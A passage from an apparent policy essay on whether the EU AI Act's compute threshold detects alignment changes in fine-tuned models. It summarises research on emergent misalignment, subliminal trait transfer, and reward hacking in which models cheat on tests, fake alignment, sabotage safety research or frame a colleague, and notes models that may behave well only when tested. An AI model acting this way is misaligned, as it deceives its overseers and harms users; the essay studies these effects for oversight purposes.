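| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 | 0.425 |
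| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The models all trained on the same data, so compute rose roughly in line with the number of parameters. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model took about nine times as much compute as fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model. But the rank correlation between a model's size and its average shift is about −0.1, which is too weak to indicate a relationship among eight models.

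These scores are rough. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary by chance. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence rather than misalignment. The adapters could reach only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may be why it barely changed.

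For twelve of the thirteen datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. These copies showed almost no shift. The good and bad versions involved nearly the same amount of training, so no compute threshold could separate them. A threshold low enough to catch a fine-tune on bad financial advice would also catch a fine-tune on good financial advice.

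Betley and colleagues had already found something similar with the insecure code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The model still learned to write the code, but the context no longer implied that the writer wanted to harm someone.

The same paper suggests why so little training is enough. It identifies a small set of patterns in a model's internal activity that exist before any fine-tuning, and it finds that several kinds of bad data strengthen them. When the researchers removed those patterns during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had never been fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4% without any training. They also found that spreading a fixed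 amount of bad data over more subjects made the model worse, with no increase in training.

The original result has not always replicated. Domingues and colleagues' insecure-code fine-tunes averaged 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. This may be because the training was light or the models differ from GPT-4o. The same fine-tunes still shifted discrimination by 0.18, so testing with the eight questions alone would have been misleadingly reassuring.

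### How far below the threshold?

The fine-tune by Rao and colleagues used 6,000 examples, with sequences capped at 2,048 tokens. The calculation below compares its compute with that of the original training. It assumes that every example was 2,048 tokens long and that the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the figure in the Madrid publisher's example.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
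|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens, at most | 6,000 × 2,048 | 1.23 × 10^7 |
| Compute for the fine-tune | 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.23 × 10^7) | 1.03 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Compute for the original model | 6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One third of the original compute | (1.26 × 10^24) ÷ 3 | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Gap | (4.2 × 10^23) ÷ (1.03 × 10^18) | about 410,000 |

The true gap is probably larger, because most questions about money and their answers are much shorter than 2,048 tokens. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the fine-tune would have taken 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP, and the threshold would have been about 1.7 million times that amount. The formula also slightly overstates the compute for adapters, since the original parameters don't need correcting.

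A different assumption about the original training wouldn't change the conclusion. The fine-tune would have exceeded a third of the original compute only if the developer had trained the original model on fewer than 37 million tokens, roughly the text of a few hundred novels. If the original compute were unknown, the European Commission's fallback limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 32,000 times the most compute the fine-tune could have used. The fixed limit in the Commission's April 2025 draft was also too high, at about 3,200 times that amount.

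### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these experiments, someone who read the training data could have seen that the advice was bad, but that isn't always possible. In a 2026 *Nature* article, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to the trait. The traits included misalignment and preferences for particular animals.

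van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of that work on open models, since OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original researchers used. Their method had four steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loved a particular animal or person.
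2. They had the teacher continue sequences of random numbers, which it did 30,000 times.
3. They discarded badly formatted answers and kept 10,000 of the rest, each with no more than ten new numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on those numbers and asked it for its favourite.

They compared this student with another that had trained on numbers from a teacher without the special prompt. In one case, using Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The numbers contained almost no detectable sign of the teacher's preference. For the panda preference, a statistical classifier trying to distinguish the two sets of sequences scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

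A developer could therefore publish an honest summary of its training data without revealing how the data would change the model. This is a particular problem in distillation, where a filter that looks for bad content may not stop a teacher model's hidden tendency from passing to the student.

But the effect is unreliable. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral-8B. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that preferred those animals. Training on chess moves transferred preferences less well than training on numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers rewrote ordinary text instead of producing numbers, and only two of five animal preferences transferred strongly to the students.

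A preference for pandas is also very different from a tendency to deceive people. Van der Weijden and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the transfer of misalignment, so their work is better evidence for the mechanism than for its most worrying application.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) mentions another objection, that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adapters. If so, developers might avoid it by updating all the parameters, but fine-tuning with little compute often relies on such adapters. In the paper's own experiments, each student became the next teacher, and traits that reached the first student weakened only slowly over the following generations. When several firms modify a model in turn, the last firm's version could therefore inherit a tendency from a teacher model that the firm has never heard of.

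### When a model learns to cheat

Reinforcement learning can also change alignment, even if nobody deliberately includes bad examples. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a model that writes software might make its program exit before the tests run.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit scoring flaws in the company's own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Some pretended to be aligned or sabotaged safety research. Outsiders couldn't check the result directly because the models and training environments weren't public.

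In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, they described the possible hacks in the prompt but asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the models for about 150 million tokens on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the hacks. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled.

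When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, but misalignment was much less consistent. In the worst runs of this version, the misalignment rate averaged 4.0% to 6.4% across six tests. In the version with synthetic documents, only two of the four models learned to cheat, and their average rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. In one test, a model can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. One model with 7 billion parameters did this in 65% of trials. Its control also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole increase.

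Jose and Stastny (2026), of Redwood Research, got a more consistent effect from a very short training run. In *Shallow Beliefs*, they trained Llama-3.3-70B for 24 steps, with four programming problems per step. The problems had incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it ended up cheating nearly every time, and its misalignment score (an average of ten measures, on a scale from zero to one) was between 0.25 and 0.36. The score showed no such increase in runs where the model didn't learn to cheat.

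Even by a generous estimate, this training used far less compute than the EU's fallback limit. If the model had made 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each at all 96 problems, it would have produced 96 million tokens. Generating and training on those tokens would have taken about 8 × (7 × 10^10) × (9.6 × 10^7) ≈ 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/600 of the limit.

Jose and Stastny prevented most of the harm by telling the model in the training prompt that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to. As with the security course, misalignment depended on the implied reason for the behaviour, while the amount of training hardly changed. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in their models, so it's unclear how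 widely the method works.

### Can a little more training repair a model?

If a short fine-tune can make a model misaligned, another might make it aligned again. Several researchers have reported that it can, and at first Rao and colleagues did too. They trained their model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Misalignment fell sharply after only about 40 good examples, and the model then seemed to resist the second round of bad advice.

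They later noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice worked. The apparent repair had been mostly a side effect of the length difference. This makes it hard to believe that 40 examples are enough, though repair may still be possible.

A repaired model may also behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites Anthropic's study, in which later fine-tuning fixed the misbehaviour in chat-like settings but not in other settings. Domingues and colleagues cite other work in which models passed the standard tests after a fix, but misbehaved again when the prompt contained certain cues.

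Developers can also remove a model's safeguards with little training. A company could make a model misaligned and try to repair it in the same afternoon, using negligible compute in total. This is a reason to want evidence about the version that users receive, but also a reason not to put every small update through a long procedure, which could delay a repair.

### What happens after a large round of training?

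A false alarm would be a model that was trained with much more compute but kept the same tendencies. The most relevant experiment is in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which is about training between pre-training and the final stages. OpenAI started with three copies of a model similar in size to its reasoning model o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that behave well, trained another on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and gave the third no such documents. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions but no safety training.

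On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on those about good behaviour scored best and the model trained on those about bad behaviour scored worst. In more realistic conversations, these two models usually scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, none of the three averages differed significantly. OpenAI concluded that the later reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents.

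The 340 million tokens about bad AI systems were at least 28 times as much text as the financial-advice fine-tune used, yet they had a much smaller lasting effect. A little bad data therefore does not always ruin a model. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different models and tests, and documents *about* bad behaviour may teach a model less than examples of it.

It's harder to tell whether the reasoning training itself changed the models' tendencies. Alignment improved during reinforcement learning on every conversational test except one about blackmail. But on the multiple-choice questions, two of the three models stayed about the same or got slightly worse. If this stage had crossed a compute threshold, whether that was a false alarm would depend on which test the regulator chose. OpenAI also doesn't say how much compute the stage took, so we can't tell whether it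 passed the one-third threshold.

The documents that OpenAI used came from an earlier project, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had more lasting results. The project added more material about well-behaved AI systems to pre-training, and the finished model chose the misaligned option in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a model that had ordinary pre-training and the same later training. The later training reduced misalignment overall but didn't remove the difference between the models. OpenAI notes that the project didn't test whether the effect survives the reasoning training that the most advanced models now get.

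One possible explanation is that tendencies from pre-training are harder to change than those from fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites research by Ji and colleagues, who found that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pre-training was much more robust. The amount of training behind a tendency may therefore help predict how long it will last, but that is different from knowing whether a particular update has changed it.

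Jose and Stastny found that more training can also fail to have its intended effect. Before teaching Llama to cheat, they trained it on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards, the model's answers favored reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A short instruction in the prompt had protected against misalignment much better. The method did work as they had hoped when the documents linked cheating to a particular style of ethical reasoning, a connection the model didn't already have.

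Deliberate training for good behaviour can have broad effects too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas they had trained on. A large round of this training would also be an alignment-relevant change, because the old assessment would no longer describe the model. The regulator would have much less reason to worry, though.

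### Does more compute cause more change on average?

Training compute often tracks changes in alignment within a single dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how well models had learned a harmful dataset with how misaligned they had become on other subjects. They measured learning by training loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting its training data. In most cases, misalignment increased as the loss fell. They also tried several schedules for speeding up and slowing down the learning, but found no run that learned the harmful data equally well and stayed much better aligned.

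So if two firms fine-tuned the same model on the same bad financial advice and one stopped halfway, the other would probably end up with the worse model. But in some of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, after which more training could add little. Jose and Stastny saw the same kind of plateau in reinforcement learning. Once the model cheated every time, it had nothing more to learn from the scores, and misalignment stopped rising although training continued.

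A regulator, however, has to compare modifications that use different data. The matched sets of good and bad answers showed that the amount of training explains very little of the difference in alignment between such modifications.

To test the one-third criterion properly, researchers would need to train copies of one model on ordinary data, using from a millionth to half of the original compute, and measure how each copy's behaviour changed. Nobody seems to have published such a test, probably because the largest runs would be very expensive.

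Even without that evidence, it's reasonable to expect trillions of tokens of new training to change a model in some important way, because there are more opportunities for change. Old test results also become less convincing. But this common-sense argument only gives a regulator a reason to examine very large modifications. A compute threshold would also need a reason to trust small ones, which the argument doesn't provide.

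### What the one-third criterion was for

The European Commission designed the compute criterion to decide who should take on a provider's duties and never presented it as a way to detect misalignment, so a defender could fairly say that expecting it to track alignment asks too much of it. Compute has an advantage for assigning those duties, because a firm that can afford 4 × 10^23 FLOP can also afford to write documentation, while a student with a few thousand examples may not be able to.

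*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains why lawmakers might want to exempt most modifiers from direct regulation. There are many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, and regulating them directly could be impractical and burden innovation. They may also know too little about the original model to assess it properly. The paper recommends requiring the original developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, and placing carefully targeted duties on modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

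The experiments make it harder to rely on the original developer alone. The developer can restrict what customers do through its own fine-tuning service and test in advance how a model responds to some kinds of bad data. But it can't try every dataset, and the results on subliminal learning mean it couldn't be sure of recognising a harmful one. Exempting small modifiers may be the right choice, but it would leave nobody responsible for finding some changes in alignment.

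The criterion's defenders can also point out that it is only a rule of thumb, so a change that uses little compute could still meet the legal test. If someone used 6,000 examples to make one of the most capable models deceive its users and resist human control, the Commission could argue that the systemic risk had increased significantly.

That argument would be much weaker for the model that Rao and colleagues used. On the assumptions above, that model took 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eighth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Giving reckless financial advice doesn't make a model more general or more capable, so the modified version could harm thousands of people without meeting the legal test. Even with a larger model, a modifier that uses a millionth of the threshold compute has little reason to check for a change that might make it a provider.

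The other main reply is that most small fine-tunes do no harm. The results with good answers support this, since training on them left the models almost unchanged. But ordinary data isn't always safe. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the lowest-voted. Training on the highest-voted answers caused some misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-voted ones.

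Nobody knows what share of real fine-tunes changes a model's alignment, because researchers usually choose data they expect to cause trouble. The share is probably small, so finding the bad cases would take a lot of work. If 10 in 10,000 fine-tunes caused a serious change, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would produce about 500 false alarms and find at most 10 real problems. If each alarm led to the full assessment that the Code of Practice describes, with at least 20 business days for most tests, modifiers would spend about 10,000 business days assessing harmless models.

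## What could replace or supplement a compute threshold?

The best supplement to a compute threshold is probably a short test that compares how a modified model and its original behave. Such a test could catch changes in alignment that took very little training. But its results would be easier to dispute than a compute figure, and a model that detected the test could hide those changes, so there are good reasons to keep compute as a second trigger.

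### The case for compute

A firm can estimate a modification's compute before training starts, so it can find out whether it will become a provider and budget for the duties. The estimate requires little work and only a few numbers. Two engineers with the same hardware records should get similar results, and an official could compare them with the firm's cloud bill. Some disputes remain, such as whether to count the compute a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, but the Commission could settle most of them with a sentence in its guidelines.

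Behavioural tests are harder to use as a legal rule. A firm can't run them until it has trained the model, the results depend on the choice of questions, and a firm that fails can say the questions were bad. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025) called benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) "too immature" for deciding which models are general-purpose. It acknowledged that compute was an imperfect proxy but called it "currently the best metric for legal certainty".

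The objection to benchmarks is weaker when a firm runs the same test on two versions of one model. A badly worded question affects both versions, so comparing them cancels out much of the error, unless the firm has trained the new version on the test questions. The AI Office accepted benchmarks as additional evidence. Its draft presumption didn't cover speech-only models, but officials would still have treated one as general-purpose if benchmarks showed that it could do as much as a text model.

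A compute threshold can also miss large gains in capability. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a search engine. Most of these methods raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

### Comparing what two models can do

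*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change in a model's behaviour directly. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but doesn't represent the Commission's position.

Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A profile gives a model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, which evaluators estimate from how often it succeeds on tasks of increasing difficulty. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences:

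d = |C_o,1 − C_a,1| + |C_o,2 − C_a,2| + … + |C_o,n − C_a,n|

Here C_o,1 is the original model's level in the first domain, C_a,1 is the altered model's level in the same domain, and n is the number of domains. Suppose two firms modify a model in turn, with these invented results:

| Domain | Original | After the first firm | After the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
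| C | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The first firm's version is 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 away from the original. The second firm's version is 0.6 away from the one it received and 1.2 away from the original. The distances add up because the second firm didn't reverse any of the first firm's changes. A regulator can use this measure on a chain of modifications to see how far the last version has moved from the original and how much each firm contributed.

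Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest single difference, which would be 0.3 for each firm and 0.5 for both together. They prefer the sum because it includes every domain. With only four broad domains, though, either version would probably not detect that a model had become much better at one dangerous task, such as finding security flaws. The sum also counts losses in capability the same way as gains, so a firm that makes a model worse at nearly everything by compressing it to run on a phone could end up with a larger distance than a firm that makes it more capable.

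The study sets no threshold. It treats the choice as a policy decision that should take account of how many modified models each possible threshold would cover, and it lacked the data to work that out.

### Comparing answers one by one

Two models with the same profile can still answer individual questions differently. For this, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), a score that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It measures how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions, after allowing for agreement by chance:

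CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, comes from the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages the totals over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach:

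c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × the average of 1 ÷ (k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options per question. The formula adds the chance that both models are right to the chance that both choose the same wrong answer. A score of one means perfect agreement, zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and minus one means perfect disagreement.

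If an evaluator can see only the models' answers and not the probabilities, there is a simpler version that gives each chosen answer a probability of one. Suppose an original and a modified model answer 100 questions with four options each:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 75 |
| Only the original right | 5 |
| Only the modified model right | 5 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 12 |
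| Both wrong, with different answers | 3 |

The models give the same answer to 87 questions, so c_obs is 0.87. Each is right 80% of the time, so c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653. CAPA is then (0.87 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.625. If both models make their mistakes at the same levels of difficulty, their profile distance is zero, even though they answer 13 questions differently.

A regulator would have to set a threshold for the full version carefully, because even an exact copy of a model doesn't always score 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on every question and divides the rest evenly among three wrong answers. Compared with itself, it has an observed agreement of 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. Its expected agreement is also 0.52, so its score is 0. Real models would score higher because their confidence varies from question to question. The regulator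 should still compare the original with itself first, then measure how much lower the modified version scores.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think that CAPA suits narrow changes, because the regulator can choose questions on a particular subject, and that profiles suit general-purpose models better. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model has broadly become a different one, but less helpful for alignment, where a change can matter a lot without affecting what the model can do.

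### Measuring tendencies as well

If a modification changes a model's tendencies but not its abilities, the profile distance is exactly zero. For example, the modified model might score as well as before on an investing exam and correctly identify putting all your savings into one company's shares as reckless, but still advise users to do it. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding a propensity profile, but leave this to future work.

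Tendencies and abilities would be hard to combine in one sum. Suppose a regulator added a fifth number to the profile, the share of software projects in which the model disables a failing test. A rise from 1% to 6% would add 5 to the distance if measured in percentage points, but only 0.05 if measured in fractions. Either figure is arbitrary next to capability levels of three or four. Separate limits for each tendency would be clearer and would prevent small changes in ability from obscuring a serious loss of honesty.

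CAPA would be easier to adapt, by using questions whose options are different ways to behave. Suppose the original model chooses the honest option in 95 of 100 situations, and the modified model chooses it in 75 of those 95 and none of the other five. The models agree in 80 situations, expected agreement is 0.725, and CAPA is about 0.27. But a firm that made the reverse change, raising honesty from 75% to 95%, would get the same score, because the formula doesn't distinguish the earlier model from the later one. A regulator would also have to look at the honesty rates, which are probably more useful.

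Multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does in practice. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, differences between models on such questions mostly disappeared in realistic conversations.

### Can anything cheaper predict the result?

Testing every modified model could be burdensome, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider what might predict a change in behaviour. Their candidates are the cost of the modification, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as the number of parameters changed. They don't assume that any of these works, and propose a way to find out:

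1. Choose one method of alteration, such as fine-tuning with adapters, and list the features that could be measured.
2. Design experiments that vary these features systematically.
3. Carry out the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the profile distance between each original and its altered versions.
5. If one or more features predict the distance well enough, turn the threshold for distance into a threshold for those features.

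One proposal uses the example of quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Researchers would compress three older language models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter and test every version. If the models changed little at 8 and 6 bits but a great deal at 4, a regulator could treat 4-bit versions as new without testing each one. A training-compute threshold would miss these versions because this kind of quantisation involves no training.

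Researchers would have to repeat the experiments for each common method of modifying a model. Adapters need less compute than full fine-tuning, so the same amount of compute can have different effects depending on the method. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them.

A compute threshold could do well in these experiments and still be useless for alignment, because the protocol measures only capabilities. In fine-tuning experiments by Domingues and colleagues, training on bad answers made models much worse, while the same amount of training on good answers hardly changed them. Neither compute nor the amount of data would have predicted this difference in tendencies. A useful predictor would have to account for the content of the training data, such as the share of answers that an independent reviewer considers harmful. Even that would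 miss traits that models pick up from training on ordinary-looking numbers.

### Criteria for picking out risky modifications

According to Williams and colleagues, a good criterion is a reliable proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not so broad that it catches too many developers. They list many candidates, but none meets all these conditions.

A rule could depend on the type of modification, for example by covering everyone who fine-tunes a model. This rule would be easy to apply, but it would ignore how much the model has changed, and firms could avoid it by switching to methods it doesn't list. It would also cover a huge number of developers. In early 2025, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

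The type of training data may be a better guide than compute. A rule could cover anyone who fine-tunes a model on material about chemical or biological weapons, although such material is hard to separate from ordinary biology. Data that could misalign a model would be even harder to define, because it could be insecure code, bad financial advice or sequences of numbers.

Some proposals base the test on the firm rather than the model. A minimum number of employees or amount of revenue is easy to check and spares those least able to afford the duties, but Williams and colleagues consider size a poor proxy for risk. An individual could carry out the financial-advice fine-tune, which took only 6,000 examples.

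Altered safeguards are a relatively good sign of some risks. If the original model refused to explain how to make a nerve agent and the modified model explains it, a regulator has an obvious reason to step in. But checking for altered safeguards may miss emergent misalignment, which Rao and colleagues found mostly shows up as harmful answers to harmless questions.

The criterion closest to the purpose of a reassessment is whether the original developer's safety case still holds. A safety case gives the developer's reasons and evidence for considering a system acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation regulators similarly ask whether the assumptions behind an aircraft's approval still hold. The original developer could leave a margin in its safety case for likely modifications and tell other firms which changes would exceed it. This only works if the developer writes a safety case and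 shares enough of it with the firm modifying the model, and if that firm tests its own version.

### Joint testing by both developers

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose that original developers and modifiers share the work. They wrote about the April 2025 draft, not the final guidelines, but their main proposals don't depend on the differences between the two.

One proposal would keep a compute threshold of one third and add a "consequence scan", in which the modifier works through what could go wrong, who could be affected and how badly. A company would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. For example, a system that looks things up in an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but one that retrieves documents from a nuclear oversight agency might not. Unlike a compute threshold, the scan covers changes that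 involve no training.

The scan relies on the firm foreseeing the risks of a modification. It would probably catch a model trained on hate speech, because the likely outputs are easy to guess. A firm that trained a model on insecure code would expect more insecure code, but would be unlikely to expect the model to recommend that humanity serve AI. Hacker and Holweg cite this effect, known as emergent misalignment, as a reason not to assume that small fine-tunes are harmless. Their other proposal, comparative testing, handles it better.

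The original developer tests its model and documents the results. The modifier then runs the same tests on its own version, compares the results and adds tests for its particular use. If a chatbot that assesses applicants for car insurance discriminates against some of them, the comparison helps show why. The original developer is responsible if its model discriminates in the same way, but if only the modified version does, the fault is probably in the modifier's data.

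The tests have to be large enough to detect a difference. If n prompts go to each model and the rates of harmful answers are p₁ and p₂, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n)

Suppose the rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. With 2,000 prompts, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so the increase is probably real. The firm couldn't tell whether it was real with 200 prompts, because the margin would be about 1.9 points.

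Even the larger test takes little compute. Producing 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × (1.4 × 10^10) × 10^6 = 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP. That is 3% to 11% of the estimated compute for the financial-advice fine-tune, depending on the length of its training examples. Writing good questions and scoring the answers would take more work, but the original developer could do most of that once for everyone. Firms should be careful about using the original model as the judge, because Goel and colleagues found that judge models score other models higher when their answers resemble the judge's own.

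Comparative testing is less convincing as a way to assign blame. Hacker and Holweg would hold only the modifier liable if the unmodified model doesn't produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases. But Domingues and colleagues showed in experiments that some models are much easier to corrupt than others. If a model becomes deceptive after a firm trains it on slightly flawed data, its original developer may deserve part of the blame for a weakness that tests of the unmodified model wouldn't reveal.

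Liability could still encourage firms to test. EU countries have until December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, anyone counts as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available. Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model should also count as its manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It probably wouldn't cover money lost through reckless financial advice, so victims would have to rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

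### A register of models and modifications

Comparative testing is possible only if someone still has the original model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies. The files are large but manageable, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a developer didn't deposit a copy, courts could presume that a fault came from the original model until the developer showed otherwise. This presumption would need new legislation. Developers could instead show their evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. The most advanced developers might prefer this, because a central store of valuable models would be an attractive target for thieves.

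A separate voluntary register of modified models would be more useful if each entry named the version the firm had started from. Researchers who found a hidden tendency in one model could then look up the models derived from it. EU food law similarly requires a business to know who supplied a product and who received it, a rule Williams and colleagues describe as "one step back – one step forward". Developers of open models can't record everyone who downloads them, but anyone who modifies one knows which model they downloaded.

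The main problem is that both schemes are voluntary. Careful firms would take part, but a firm that had removed a model's safeguards probably wouldn't. Registration also doesn't show whether a model is safe, although it would help officials find the versions that need testing.

### How the options compare

Some options depend on how the model answers, but a model that can tell it is being tested could behave well during the test and differently with real users, or hide an ability by answering badly on purpose. This is plausible because some models in Anthropic's reward-hacking study pretended to be aligned.

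| Option | What it misses | Cost to a small firm | Who can verify it | Could a model that recognises tests defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Short training on harmful data | Very low | Anyone with the hardware records | No |
| Capability profile | Changes in tendencies, and narrow gains in ability | Moderate | Anyone with access to both models | Yes |
| CAPA | Whatever the questions don't cover, and whether a change is good or bad | Low to moderate | Anyone with access to both models, ideally including probabilities | Yes |
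| Type of modification | How much the model changed, and new methods | Very low | Anyone with the training records | No |
| Type of data | Hidden traits and unexpected effects | Low, unless the data need close review | Anyone who can inspect the data | No |
| Size of firm | Dangerous versions by individuals and small firms | None for exempt firms | Anyone with the firm's accounts | No |
| Altered safeguards | Harmful answers to harmless questions | Low | Anyone with access to both models | Yes, if the check relies on the model's answers |
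| Consequence scan | Effects that nobody foresees | Low to moderate | An expert reviewer, though opinions may differ | No |
| Comparative testing | Behaviour that nobody tests for | Low if the original developer supplies the tests | The original developer or an independent tester | Yes |
| Voluntary register | Firms that don't take part | Low | The body that runs it | No |

There is good reason to combine tests of a model's behaviour with records of compute and the type of data used, because the model might defeat the tests. The records reveal little about behaviour, but the model can't defeat them and they cost almost nothing to keep.

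### A short test for every release, a full assessment for a few

Williams and colleagues sketch a rule for modifications to models that are already regulated. The modifier has to register if it has knowingly changed the model's safeguards in a significant way, or if it has other reasons to believe that the change could have created unacceptable risks. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or the use of a lot of compute. A modifier that has to register must also show that the risks are acceptable or that it has reduced them enough.

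This rule would cost most firms little, but it depends on what the modifier knows. A firm that has tested its model and found more deception has reason to believe something is wrong. A firm that hasn't tested its model can honestly say it has no such reason. The rule would therefore give firms an incentive not to test.

Requiring a short comparative test would remove that incentive. Every firm that releases a modified general-purpose model would record the version it started from, the compute it used, the source of its data and any changes to safeguards. It would then test the new version on about 2,000 prompts, including harmless questions, practical tasks and dangerous requests. The model would need a full assessment if the firm had knowingly weakened safeguards, used more than a third of the original compute, or found that harmful behaviour had increased by more than a fixed amount. These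 limits would be set before anyone knew the results, as in a device maker's predetermined change control plan.

The main drawback would be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 modifications cause a serious change, and the test catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would then flag 8 modifications correctly and about 500 wrongly. A second test, equally accurate but of a different kind, could check the flagged models before anyone starts a full assessment.

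| Step | Harmless modifications left | Serious changes left |
|---|---|---|
| All modifications | 9,990 | 10 |
| After the short test | About 500 | 8 |
| After the second test | About 25 | About 6 |

If each full assessment took 20 business days, firms would spend about 620 days on assessments instead of about 10,000, but the regulator would miss two more of the serious changes. These figures optimistically assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. A harmless model with a blunt style might fail any test based on conversation, so the second test should use something else, such as practical tasks with tools.

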